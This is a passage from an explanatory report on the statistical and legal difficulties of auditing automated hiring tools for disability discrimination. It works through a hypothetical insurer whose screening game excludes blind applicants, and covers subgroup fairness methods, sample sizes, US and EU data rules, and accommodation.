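In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population that is half Black and half white, and half male and half female, with race and sex unrelated. A program accepts all Black men and all white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it passes demographic parity tests for race and for sex, but it accepts no Black women. They call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a chosen result.

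Their solution is to check every subgroup in a large class, such as all combinations of the recorded protected attributes. They do not check every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect program is unfair to the set of people it got wrong, if the auditor is allowed to define that set afterward. The auditor has to fix the class of subgroups in advance. Every subgroup g in the class must then satisfy

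(share of applicants in g) × |overall selection rate − selection rate of g| ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. A program that satisfies this has no subgroup in the class that is both large and very differently treated. The guarantee for a small subgroup is much weaker. Blind applicants are 0.4% of the insurer's pool and their selection rate is 20 points below the overall rate, so their violation is 0.004 × 0.20 = 0.0008. An auditor who set γ at 0.01 would approve the game. At that tolerance, it could reject every member of any subgroup that made up 5% of applicants or less.

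There is a statistical reason for weighting by size. Grazioso and colleagues point out that the number of subgroups grows combinatorially with the number of attributes, and many subgroups contain too few people to estimate their rates reliably. Ten yes-or-no questions about disability would define 1,024 combinations, more than the insurer's 800 disabled applicants. Kearns and colleagues prove that an auditor can estimate the weighted violation of every subgroup at once, to within an error ε, from a sample roughly proportional to the complexity of the class of subgroups divided by ε². Detecting a violation of 0.0008 requires a smaller ε than that, which makes 1/ε² more than 1.5 million. This is a worst-case figure for all the subgroups together, and testing one named group takes far fewer people.

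Finding the worst-treated subgroup can also be computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues show that, in the worst case, it is as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient general solution. Ordinary learning methods did well enough on real data. Using a dataset about communities and crime, the researchers trained programs with approximately equal false-positive rates across subgroups defined by weighted combinations of 18 protected attributes.

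Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, did the same for calibration. Ordinary calibration allows a program to ignore differences between people in the same group. In the insurer's first table, 24 of the 60 people in group B would do the job well. A program that gave all 60 a score of 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated for group B, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would reject all 24 capable people.

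Multicalibration closes this loophole by requiring approximate calibration inside many overlapping subgroups. If some rule based on the recorded data can pick out the capable people in group B, the program can no longer give them all 0.4. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an existing predictor can be made multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy, which makes the method more attractive to a business than one that gives up accuracy to equalize rates.

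Here too, the guarantee covers only subgroups above a minimum share of the population. The number of examples the proof requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, so adding subgroups increases it only slightly. But it also grows in proportion to 1/(minimum share)^1.5. Lowering the minimum from 10% of the population to 0.4%, the share of blind applicants in the insurer's pool, multiplies the requirement by 125. Like ordinary calibration, multicalibration requires outcomes, and the insurer has none for its blind applicants because it has never hired one through the game.

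Neither method can protect a group that the data do not identify. In both, a subgroup is defined by a rule that software can apply to a record, such as "female and over 50". If nothing in the record indicates blindness, no rule can pick out the blind applicants. A single box marked "disabled" would let an auditor examine disabled women or disabled people over 50, but not blind people. Employers rarely have even that much information, partly because the ADA restricts what they may ask before making an offer. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that when there are too few examples or the attributes are too limited, the data may be "insufficient for multicalibration to provide meaningful guarantees".

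One advantage of multicalibration is that its subgroups don't have to be defined by disability. A rule such as "made no clicks in the first minute" might happen to pick out most of the blind applicants. But to score them accurately, the program would have to learn how well people in that subgroup do the job, and it has no data on that because none of them ever got through the game.

### How many people a test needs

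Even if the insurer knows which applicants are blind, forty people are enough to detect some kinds of discrimination but far too few to detect others.

If the game were fair to blind applicants, each would have a 20% chance of passing, and on average 8 of the 40 would pass. The actual number would vary by luck. The four-fifths line is at 16%, or 6.4 people, so the group falls below it whenever six or fewer pass. The binomial distribution gives the probability:

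P(6 or fewer pass) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(40−k), for k = 0 to 6, = 0.286

A perfectly fair game would therefore fall below the line about 29% of the time. If the insurer's 800 disabled applicants consisted of twenty groups of 40, and the game were fair to all of them, five or six groups would normally still fall below the line. An employer that investigated each one would spend most of its time on differences caused by chance.

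Statisticians deal with this by asking whether luck could plausibly explain the result. By the usual convention, a shortfall is significant if a fair test would produce one at least that large less than 2.5% of the time. (The other 2.5% of the familiar 5% is for unusually high results.) For 40 people, this means that two or fewer pass, which a fair game would produce 0.8% of the time. Three or fewer would happen 2.8% of the time. The same binomial calculation with other pass rates shows how often each method would raise an alarm:

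| True pass rate of blind applicants | Chance of falling below the four-fifths line | Chance of a significant shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (fair) | 29% | 0.8% |
| 16% | 54% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 22% |
| 5% | over 99% | 68% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Total exclusion is easy to detect once somebody looks for it. The chance that 40 blind applicants would all fail a fair game is 0.8^40, or about one in 7,500. In the insurer's case, averaging hid the problem, rather than the group's small size. Small group size matters when a tool lowers a group's chances without excluding everyone in it. If the game halved blind applicants' chances of passing, a significance test would miss the effect nearly four times out of five.

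The number of people needed to detect a smaller gap follows from a standard formula. Suppose the true pass rate for blind applicants is 16%, exactly at the four-fifths line, and the insurer wants an 80% chance of a significant result. Statisticians call that chance the test's power. Taking the 20% rate as known, which is reasonable with 9,200 people in the comparison group, the insurer needs

n = [(1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.84 × √(0.16 × 0.84)) / (0.20 − 0.16)]²

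n = [(0.784 + 0.308) / 0.04]² ≈ 745

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The insurer needs roughly 750 blind applicants, who make up 0.4% of its pool, so it needs 750 / 0.004, or about 190,000 applicants in all. For a pass rate of 10%, the same formula gives about 107 blind applicants and 27,000 applicants in all, and few employers give the same test to that many people.

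Testing many groups makes exclusion harder to detect. An auditor who checks twenty groups will probably find some "significant" results by chance, and the simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of groups. With twenty groups of 40, a shortfall is then significant only if nobody in the group passes. The total exclusion of blind applicants would still be significant, but the result for applicants with a tremor, of whom 2 in 40 passed, would not.

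Groups defined by combinations of disabilities are too small to test. If blindness and hand tremor occurred independently, a pool of 10,000 would contain 0.16 people with both on average, and about six in seven such pools would contain none. A person with both could still bring a screen-out claim.

### Tests that adjust for size

Since 2024, researchers have put a good deal of effort into small groups, some of it into making the tests more careful. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed threshold of a typical audit with a test that depends on the size of the group. For large groups, the test uses a normal approximation. For small ones, it starts from a neutral assumption about the selection rates, updates that assumption with the observed counts, and simulates the range of gaps consistent with those counts. A gap counts as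 a violation only if that range excludes zero.

The new test was compared with a fixed threshold of 10 percentage points on two standard datasets, one on income and the other the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. The fixed threshold flagged small groups whose gaps could have been luck, and it missed at least one smaller gap in a group large enough that the gap was clearly real. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed threshold found a violation in about half of 20 random splits of the data, while the new test gave the same answer every time.

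Ferrara and colleagues also calculated the minimum group size their test needs. When a program rejects 90% of people, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can find it disadvantaged, even if all of them are rejected. An employer that selective could reject all 30 of its blind applicants without a statistically significant result. At the insurer's rejection rate of 80%, the minimum is 17 by the binomial calculation above.

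*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) also shows that gaps are harder to detect in small groups. In a simulation, the researchers planted the same gap of 0.15 in groups of different sizes. Their method certified the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. *FairTree* (2026) introduces a test that kept high power in simulations of 500 people even when the minority group was only 20% of the sample, while an older kind of test had low power at every group size. That is an improvement, but 20% of 500 is 100 people, and at the insurer's rate a sample of 500 would contain two blind applicants.

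*KAISEN* (2026) audited models that predict patients' medical risks. Of the 15 ways of dividing patients that the researchers tested, 12 had too few people to reliably detect a gap as large as the one observed. The largest gaps appeared when they combined two characteristics, such as race and type of insurance, but the smallest of those groups had only 30 to 45 patients, and the researchers had not planned significance tests for them. They concluded that their audit could not distinguish "absence of disparity from absence of resolution", and that audits should report this limitation.

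### Borrowing from other groups

Better tests can show an auditor that the data are insufficient. Researchers are also trying to learn more from the data by using what is known about other groups.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) shows how small subgroups can become, using hospital records of people with diabetes. The test set had 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 were women and 620 were women over 80, but only six were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of race, age and sex had fewer than 25 members. The paper fits one statistical model to all the groups together. The model estimates an effect for each race, age band and sex, and adds a separate effect for a combination only when the data support one strongly enough. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 therefore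 draws on data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other patients over 80.

The method's estimates were considerably more accurate than separate calculations for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and the margins of error were up to 20% narrower without becoming less reliable. When the researchers applied the method to speech-recognition software, it moved the two most extreme error rates, those of Black men and white women, closer to the average. It moved them further when the researchers treated the data as coming from 105 speakers instead of 4,282 audio clips.

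That pull toward the average is called shrinkage, and it is where the trouble begins for disability. A simpler method that Herlihy and colleagues used for comparison makes the mechanism easy to see:

estimate = m + w × (z − m), where w = t² / (t² + s²)

Here z is a group's observed rate and m is the average across groups. The sampling variance s² measures how much chance affects z, so it is large for small groups. The variance t² measures how much the groups' true rates differ. When s² is large compared with t², w is close to zero and the estimate is close to m.

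For the insurer's blind applicants, z is 0, m is 0.20 and s² is 0.20 × 0.80 / 40 = 0.004. If the true pass rates of disability groups typically differ by about 3 percentage points, t² is 0.0009, w is 0.18 and the estimate is 16.3%. The auditor would report that blind applicants pass at about 16%, with an impact ratio of 0.82, just above the four-fifths threshold, although none of them passed. If their true rate were 16.3%, the chance that all 40 would fail would be less than one in a thousand.

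A larger t would help. If the groups' true rates typically differed by 10 points, the estimate would be 5.7%. Analysts usually estimate t from the data, and the result would be large if many disability groups had very different rates. But if the game works for most disabilities and fails for a few, most of the groups will look alike, t may come out small, and the analyst will attribute much of the failure to chance. Borrowing from other groups assumes that the groups resemble one another, but the auditor is trying to find out whether blind applicants resemble other disabled applicants in their ability to play the game.

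The raw figures can mislead too. Twenty fair groups of 40 would produce five or six false alarms, and shrinkage would remove most of them. Its estimates are also closer to the truth on average across all the groups. Herlihy and colleagues scored the methods by that average, but a method can do very well on it and still be badly wrong about one group.

Pooling is safer when the groups share the same barrier. Blind applicants and applicants with a tremor may both fail because the game requires them to hit moving targets with a mouse. Only 2 of the 80 applicants in these two groups passed, a result with a probability of less than 1 in 200,000 if the game were fair. But the auditor would have to know about the moving targets to know that the two groups belong together, and that knowledge is already better evidence than a pass rate.

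A more promising option is to combine data about the same group from different employers. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where many clients buy the same AI model and each checks it on its own data. A client could calculate each group's rate separately, which is unbiased but very noisy for small groups, or give every group the overall average, which is stable but biased unless all the groups are the same. SureMap uses the data to choose an estimate between these two, and can include results from other clients. Using other clients' data improved accuracy in every setting tested, even with only one additional client. Clients would need to share only group averages and counts, not individual records.

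This could substantially help a vendor that sells the same game to many employers. Nineteen employers with pools like the insurer's would have 760 blind applicants between them, enough to detect a fall from 20% to 16%. Using the method would mean assuming that the game affects blind applicants similarly at each employer, which is far more plausible than assuming that it affects blind people and people with diabetes similarly. That assumption might still be wrong if one employer used an accessible version or a different pass mark. Every employer would also need to know which of its applicants were blind.

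### Bounds on the worst-off group

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes a way to audit a model without naming groups. The auditor chooses a minimum share of the population, such as 5%, and a set of recorded characteristics. The method predicts the model's error for each combination of characteristics, then averages the predicted errors of the 5% of people for whom they are highest. No group defined by those characteristics can do worse on average if it is at least that large. The auditor can also find the smallest group size for which the worst case is still acceptable.

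The researchers tried this on models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. The best dose can vary tenfold between patients, so a bad prediction can be dangerous. Four common types of model had similar errors, both on average and in the worst case. But for the worst-off 5% of patients, the error was as much as six times the average. An average would have hidden that, and a check by race or age alone might have too.

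The method suits disability in that nobody has to list the disabilities in advance. But 5% of the insurer's pool is 500 people. A guarantee that no group of 500 has more than 10% of its members wrongly rejected would still allow 50 wrongful rejections, which could include all 40 blind applicants even if every one of them could do the job. The auditor could lower the minimum share to 0.4%, but the result would then depend on about 40 people, and the margin of error would grow again. The chosen characteristics must also distinguish blind applicants from everyone else. Otherwise, the method will average the errors made on blind applicants over everyone who shares their recorded characteristics.

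### Leaving small groups out

Auditors often deal with small groups by dropping them or, as Herlihy and colleagues note, merging them into a category such as "other". New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, for example, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The city's rules require impact ratios by sex and by race and ethnicity, but not by disability. They also let the auditor leave any category that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratio calculations. The auditor must justify the omission and still report the category's selection rate and number of applicants.

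If the insurer applied the same rule to disabilities, the cutoff would be 200 people, and the auditor could omit both the blind applicants and those with a tremor. There is a reasonable argument for omitting groups this small, since even a fair game would put a group of 40 below the four-fifths line 29% of the time. But a percentage is a poor measure of whether a group is large enough to test. In a pool of 200,000, about 800 applicants would be blind, enough to detect a disparity at the four-fifths line, and the auditor could still omit them because they would be 0.4% of the data. The requirement to report the raw numbers is therefore valuable, because a reader who saw "40 applicants, selection rate 0%" could suspect a problem without an impact ratio.

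*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends publishing group sizes, raw gaps and margins of error together, and treating a group that is too small to test as unresolved instead of fair. The auditor can then collect more data, or examine how the program makes decisions, which features it uses, and how a disability might affect those features.

European law allows such evidence. The EU's definition of indirect discrimination covers a practice that "would put" people at a particular disadvantage, so, as Grazioso and colleagues explain, an auditor can assess a system before it has harmed anybody. Binns and Kirkham note that in Britain a claimant may use statistics to show indirect discrimination but does not have to. The insurer could have asked one blind person to try its game and learned that it does not work with a screen reader, without waiting for 750 blind people to apply.

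## Why auditors cannot see who is disabled

The insurer's 40 blind applicants were easy to count because an all-knowing observer had labeled them. A real auditor works from the employer's records, which often include sex and race but rarely disability.

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves this gap in place. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. Its audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, using categories from a federal workforce report that does not cover disability. The insurer could therefore publish a complete and favorable audit of its game even if no blind applicant had ever passed it. The city requires employers to tell candidates how to request an accommodation or a different selection process, but its rules do not require employers to offer a different process.

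### What employers may ask

In the United States, the ADA keeps disability out of hiring records. Before making a conditional job offer, an employer may not ask applicants whether they have a disability or give them a medical examination. The EEOC counts a question as a disability-related inquiry if it asks about disability directly or is likely to elicit information about a disability. An assessment is a medical examination if it seeks information about a person's impairments or health. An employer can violate these rules even if the applicant has no disability.

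After a conditional offer, an employer may ask medical questions if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. Once the person starts work, any medical question must be job-related and consistent with business necessity.

A screening tool rejects people before the offer, so the blind applicant never reaches the stage at which the insurer could ask about her sight. Everyone who does reach that stage has passed the screen, and an auditor cannot calculate a selection rate from them alone.

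Employers do learn about some disabilities earlier, when applicants request accommodations for the hiring process. They may ask whether an applicant will need one, but they must keep any medical information they receive confidential and store it apart from the personnel file. This information also covers only applicants who foresaw a problem with the test and were willing to say so.

Until recently, federal contractors collected fuller data on disability. Under rules issued in 2013, larger contractors had to invite every applicant to fill in a form that asked about disability and offered the answers yes, no, or "I do not want to answer". They also had to invite employees to answer every five years, keep figures on disabled applicants and hires, and compare the disabled share of their workforce with a goal of 7%. An auditor could use those figures to calculate a rough selection rate for disabled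 applicants, but not a separate rate for blind applicants.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026) ended these requirements. The department now considers the invitation a prohibited inquiry, even though answering was voluntary, because in its view the ADA "regulates the employer's act of asking, not the act of answering". The ban does not cover information that people offer unprompted.

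This contradicts the EEOC's 1995 guidance, which let employers invite applicants to identify themselves for affirmative action if they made clear that answering was voluntary. A court could still prefer the EEOC's reading, but few employers will want to litigate the question. Goldstein (2026), in *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability*, advised employers that from September 21, 2026, they could no longer invite applicants to self-identify unless Congress or a court intervened. He considered the rule for current employees unsettled. He also warned that contractors whose state or local government requires the data may be unable to comply with both sets of rules.

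The National Organization on Disability's *What Employers Need to Know* argues that employers who keep collecting disability data will understand their workforce better. That is probably true, but collecting it from applicants now carries a legal risk.

Britain's Equality Act also restricts health questions before a job offer, but it makes an exception for diversity monitoring. British employers can therefore lawfully collect the disability data that American auditors lack, if applicants are willing to answer.

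### What people choose to tell

Many disabled applicants are unwilling to disclose their disability, and they have good reasons. In *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (2018), Ameri, Schur and colleagues sent applications from well-qualified fictional candidates to 6,016 advertised accounting jobs. A third of the cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, a third disclosed Asperger's syndrome, and a third mentioned no disability. Neither condition was likely to affect productivity in the job. Candidates who disclosed a disability received 26% fewer positive responses, an impact ratio of 0.74, and the gap was similar for both conditions. It came mostly from applications by more experienced candidates, and from private companies with fewer than 15 employees, which the ADA does not cover.

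The experiment covered only one profession and two conditions, so the figure may differ for others. But because the researchers controlled what each letter disclosed, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

People also have reason to worry about where the information will go. Trewin describes how ACT, an American testing organization, passed information about students' disabilities to the colleges they were applying to. Students sued, and ACT later agreed to pay $16 million to settle.

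Surveys suggest that employers know about only a fraction of their disabled staff. In 2017 the Center for Talent Innovation, a research group, found that 30% of college-educated American office workers met the federal definition of disability. Of those, 39% had told their manager and 21% had told human resources. In a 2023 Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 28,000 employees in 16 countries, about a quarter reported a disability or a health condition that limited a major life activity. Most companies report that 4% to 7% of their workforce is disabled. Part of that gap may come from different definitions, but much of it is probably due to nondisclosure. One disabled man told the U.S. Department of Labor that its self-identification data were unreliable because many people with non-obvious disabilities, himself included, often chose not to disclose.

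Missing answers distort an audit most when the disabled people who disclose differ from those who don't. Suppose that 800 of 10,000 applicants are disabled, but only 200 of them say so. Among applicants who aren't disabled, 20% pass a test. The 200 who disclose have conditions that don't lower their scores, and 40 of them (20%) pass. The other 600 have conditions such as depression or dyslexia that do lower their scores, and only 48 of them (8%) pass.

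| Applicants | Number | Pass | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as disabled | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Everyone else in the records | 9,800 | 1,888 | 19.3% |
| Actually disabled | 800 | 88 | 11% |
| Actually not disabled | 9,200 | 1,840 | 20% |

In the records, disabled applicants do slightly better than everyone else, but the true impact ratio is 0.11 / 0.20 = 0.55. If the 200 had been a random sample of the 800, their selection rate would have been close to 11% and the auditor would have seen the problem. A larger sample of similar volunteers would not help.

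### Who counts as disabled

Even if everyone answers fully and honestly, the number of people counted as disabled depends on the question. The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey asks yes-or-no questions about whether people have serious difficulty hearing, seeing, concentrating, walking, dressing or bathing, or doing errands alone. In 2023 the bureau proposed switching to an international set of questions that asks how much difficulty people have, from "no difficulty" to "cannot do at all", and counting people as disabled if they reported at least "a lot of difficulty" with any activity.

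In the bureau's test, the proposed change cut the measured share of disabled people from 13.9% to 8.1%. Including people who reported "some difficulty" would have raised it to 31.7%. Supporters valued the international comparison and the information about severity. Disability advocates objected that the new count would miss many people, including some with chronic illnesses or psychiatric conditions, and could affect funding and services. After receiving more than 12,000 public comments, the bureau announced in February 2024 that it would keep the existing questions for the 2025 survey.

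The choice also affects a fairness audit. If the insurer's pool of 10,000 matched these national figures, the same 40 blind applicants would belong to disabled groups of very different sizes. The last column shows the disabled group's selection rate if all 40 failed the game and everyone else passed at a rate of 20%.

| Who counts as disabled | Share of people | Number in the pool | Disabled group's selection rate |
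|---|---|---|---|
| At least "a lot of difficulty" | 8.1% | 810 | 19.0% |
| Yes to an existing question | 13.9% | 1,390 | 19.4% |
| At least "some difficulty" | 31.7% | 3,170 | 19.7% |

A broader definition of disability makes the exclusion of blind applicants slightly harder to notice, while a narrower one leaves out people who may have legal rights. No survey question matches the ADA, which also protects people with a past disability and people whom an employer wrongly believes to be disabled. An applicant could not report the employer's belief on a form.

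Disability also changes over time. Under the ADA, a condition with symptoms that come and go still counts as a disability if it substantially limits a major life activity when active. Someone with multiple sclerosis might truthfully answer differently in different years when asked if they have a disability. The contractors' five-year cycle would have missed many such changes.

Disability also depends on the setting. Trewin follows the UN convention in treating it as a mismatch between a person's needs and the available infrastructure. An employee who writes with voice recognition software may produce reports as fast as anyone, but a program that rates productivity by keystrokes would count them as idle. A wheelchair user may have no trouble with either the reports or the program. An auditor who knew only that both employees were recorded as "disabled" could not tell which of them the program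 is likely to misjudge.

### Protecting groups without labels

Some researchers have tried to make models fairer without knowing who belongs to which group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues developed one of the best-known methods in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). Training normally minimizes a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. A small group can have a high loss without moving the average much. The new method instead minimizes an upper limit on the average loss of any group that makes up at least a share α of the population:

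C × √(average of (loss − η)₊²) + η, where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1)

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. Anyone whose loss is below the cutoff η adds nothing to the average, so training concentrates on the people the model predicts worst, whoever they are. The method sets η along with the model. In a text-prediction experiment, it increased satisfaction among the minority of users whose text was in African American English.

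Protecting a group as small as the insurer's blind applicants requires an extreme value of C. It rises from 5.7 for a group that makes up 20% of the population to 352 for one that makes up 0.4%, and at 352 a few very bad predictions can dominate training.

Many of those predictions will look bad only because the records are wrong. Suppose the insurer has performance records for 10,000 clerks. Careless managers marked 300 good clerks as failures, and the model had given each a 90% chance of success. A common measure of loss is −ln(probability the model gave to the recorded outcome), which is −ln 0.1 = 2.30 for each of the 300. Another 40 clerks are blind and did well, but the model had given each only a 20% chance of success, for a lower loss of −ln 0.2 = 1.61.

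When η is 1, each person's weight in training is proportional to their loss minus 1. The mislabeled clerks have a total weight of 300 × 1.30 = 390, and the blind clerks have 40 × 0.61 = 24. The blind clerks therefore receive about 6% of the combined weight, and the rest goes to the clerks whose managers mislabeled them.

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues tried to fix this in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020). They trained two models against each other, one to make predictions and the other to give more weight to the kinds of people the first predicts poorly. Because the second model computes its weights from the recorded features and outcomes, it can single out a recognizable type of person but not randomly scattered errors. The method improved accuracy for the worst-off groups by race and sex on data about incomes and law students, but did not improve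 it significantly on data about criminal defendants.

Race and sex often correlate with other information in such data. If nothing in a blind clerk's record sets her apart from other clerks, the second model cannot distinguish her record from the clerical mistakes.

Both methods also depend on the recorded outcome being sound. Suppose a blind clerk failed because the insurer's claims software did not work with her screen reader, and the model had given her a 90% chance of failing. Her loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11, among the lowest in the data, so neither method would focus on her case. Applicants whom the game rejected have no performance records. These methods are useful when a model predicts badly for a sizable group and the outcomes are sound, but disability cases often meet neither condition.

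### Guessing who is disabled

An auditor could infer disability from other data, as lenders' auditors sometimes infer race from surnames and addresses. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a response by accessibility researchers to a US government request for comments, warns that disability is increasingly easy to detect from ordinary data such as mouse movements.

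When a group is rare, even a good detector can flag more people outside the group than in it. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90% of the insurer's blind applicants and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,960. It flags 36 blind people and about 100 sighted ones. None of the blind applicants passed the game, but about 20 of the 100 sighted ones did, so the flagged group appears to have a selection rate of 20 / 136, or 15%. The impact ratio would be 0.73, which is low enough to prompt an investigation. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of sighted applicants, the ratio would rise to 0.93, which would look like a minor difference even though every blind applicant was excluded.

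An auditor who knew the detector's error rates could correct for them, but measuring those rates requires a sample of people whose disabilities are known. The correction also assumes that the detector has the same error rates for people who pass and people who fail. A detector that looks for slow responses would violate that assumption, because slow players are more likely to fail the game whether or not they are blind. The resulting bias can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. Chen, Kallus and colleagues showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019) that guessing people's race from a proxy can exaggerate a disparity in lending.

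Inferring disability may also be illegal. The EEOC warned that a tool that could identify applicants' medical conditions would violate the ADA if an employer used it before making a conditional offer. An employer that ran such a tool on applicants to check its game for bias would be taking a serious risk, even if no recruiter saw the results.

The privacy harm does not depend on the employer's motive. *Accessibility Considerations* points out that a system able to detect a disability can also track its progression, possibly before the person has a diagnosis, and that others could use the information to deny people jobs, housing or education. A wrong guess about someone's disability can also hurt them if an employer acts on it.

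### Third parties and volunteers

Applicants might be more willing to disclose a disability to an organization that has no say in whether they get the job. Veale and Binns proposed in *Fairer Machine Learning in the Real World* (2017) that trusted third parties could hold sensitive data and, on an employer's behalf, use it to check for discrimination. The employer would send the applicants' results to the third party, which would match them with disability records it had collected separately and return only totals.

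Such a body could estimate selection rates for the people who agreed to take part. By serving many employers that use the same game, it could also collect data on enough blind applicants to avoid the problem of small samples. It would learn little about people who declined, who may have experienced the test differently. Its legal position in the United States is also doubtful, because employers can be liable for the acts of their agents. A disability question from an organization working for the insurer might therefore count as the insurer's own.

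A volunteer panel avoids that difficulty because its members are not applying for a job. The insurer could pay 20 blind people who have done claims work to play the game. It would know their disabilities and have evidence of their ability, both of which its applicant records lack. It could also watch them play and find out what went wrong.

The insurer can use the panel to estimate how often a barrier stops people like its members. If none of the 20 could finish the game, the insurer could be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of similar people would manage it, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05. If all 20 finished, a barrier might still affect up to 14% of similar people. With five volunteers, the limit would be 45%. A small panel is therefore much better at revealing a serious barrier than at ruling one out.

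The insurer cannot use a panel to estimate the selection rate of real applicants, because panel members may be more confident with technology than other blind people and may play differently when no job is at stake. But the insurer needs to know whether its game shuts people out, and it can learn more about that from a panel than from the applicant data it is likely to have.

### Data protection law in Europe

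European law restricts how organizations obtain and use disability data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and, in a similar form, in the UK, treats information about disability as health data, a specially protected category. To use it, an organization needs the ordinary legal basis required for any personal data and must also meet one of ten further conditions. According to Binns and Kirkham, the protection extends to any processing that reveals a disability, so it would probably cover inferring a disability from mouse movements.

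Explicit consent is the simplest of those conditions, but it must be freely given, and applicants may not feel free to refuse an employer. Binns and Kirkham suggest relying on other conditions, including research and reasons of "substantial public interest". Under UK law, monitoring equality of opportunity is one such reason, so a British employer can compare how its video-interview software scores people with and without speech impairments.

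The EU AI Act now offers a route of its own. Until July 2026, the act let only providers of high-risk systems, a class that includes hiring software, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. An organization may use the data only where strictly necessary, and it must:

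- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job;
- limit re-use of the data, and protect it with measures such as replacing names with codes;
- control and document who has access;
- keep the data from other parties;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why it needed the data.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked for the strict-necessity limit in January 2026, as the National Law Review reported. Lawmakers kept it.

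The ban on access by other parties may be the hardest condition for disability audits. It appears to stop an employer from relying on Article 4a to send its applicants' disability records to a trusted third party. The third party might have to collect the data itself under another legal basis. The duty to delete data also makes it harder to build up enough records on a rare disability over several years.

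Article 4a gives permission but does not require anyone to answer questions about disability. It also expressly does not require the deployers and other organizations it newly covers to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed many high-risk obligations to 2027 and 2028.

Binns and Kirkham identify a sharper conflict that arises when an employer wants to use disability in the decision itself. Suppose video software gives low scores to applicants with speech impairments. Equality law allows the employer to treat disabled people more favorably and may require an adjustment, such as discounting the score for those applicants. The software can make that adjustment automatically only if it has data on which applicants have speech impairments.

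The GDPR allows fully automated decisions with serious effects to use sensitive data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. Valid consent is doubtful in hiring, and the British equality-monitoring condition does not cover decisions about particular people. An employer might therefore discriminate by ignoring an impairment, or break data protection law by taking it into account. Binns and Kirkham conclude that in such cases there may be no lawful way to use the system. They think this could sometimes be a good result, because it would prevent the use of a harmful system with an inadequate technical fix. Britain has since loosened its rules on automated decisions in general but kept tight limits on those that use sensitive data.

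The conflict concerns only decisions that no human meaningfully takes part in. An applicant can tell a recruiter about a speech impairment, and the recruiter can set the video score aside and interview her another way. The employer can also offer every applicant a written alternative without asking why they want it. Neither solution requires the software to have data on who is disabled, though the first depends on the applicant's willingness to disclose.

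## Why an accurate score can still reject a qualified person

Even if auditors knew every applicant's disability and every subgroup were large enough to test, equalized odds and calibration could still miss disability discrimination. Both compare a program's predictions with an outcome, and that outcome may be the wrong one.

The EEOC's 2022 guidance on AI gives examples of two errors. A test may measure an applicant's impairment instead of their skill. Or it may correctly predict how they would perform under ordinary working conditions, even though the employer has a duty to change those conditions.

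### Measuring the impairment

In one example, an employer requires a score of 90% on a video game that tests memory. A blind applicant fails because she can't see the game, even though she may have a very good memory and be able to do a job that requires one.

An auditor with complete records would usually catch this. Suppose 1,000 blind people apply and 600 of them have the memory the job requires, but none pass. The true-positive rate for blind applicants is 0%. If 80% of sighted applicants with the required memory pass, the program fails equalized odds by 80 percentage points.

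The auditor needs a measure of memory or job performance that doesn't depend on sight. If the employer rated its staff with a similar visual test, blind employees' poor ratings would make the game's scores seem accurate.

### Predicting performance under the wrong conditions

The other error is harder to catch because the prediction is correct. Some personality tests look for applicants who resemble an employer's most successful employees, and they may measure the ability to ignore distractions. An applicant with PTSD might get a low score. The EEOC supposes that the score is accurate and that the applicant would struggle with distractions under "typical working conditions". But the employer might have to provide a quiet workstation or allow noise-cancelling headphones, and the test does not predict how the applicant would work with those. A simple rule can cause the same problem. A chatbot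 that rejects cashier applicants who cannot stand for long might turn away a wheelchair user who could work at a lowered cash register.

Statisticians describe such cases with potential outcomes, the results that the same person would have under different conditions. For the insurer's clerks:

- Y(0) = 1 if the person would do the job well without accommodation
- Y(a) = 1 if the person would do the job well with accommodation a

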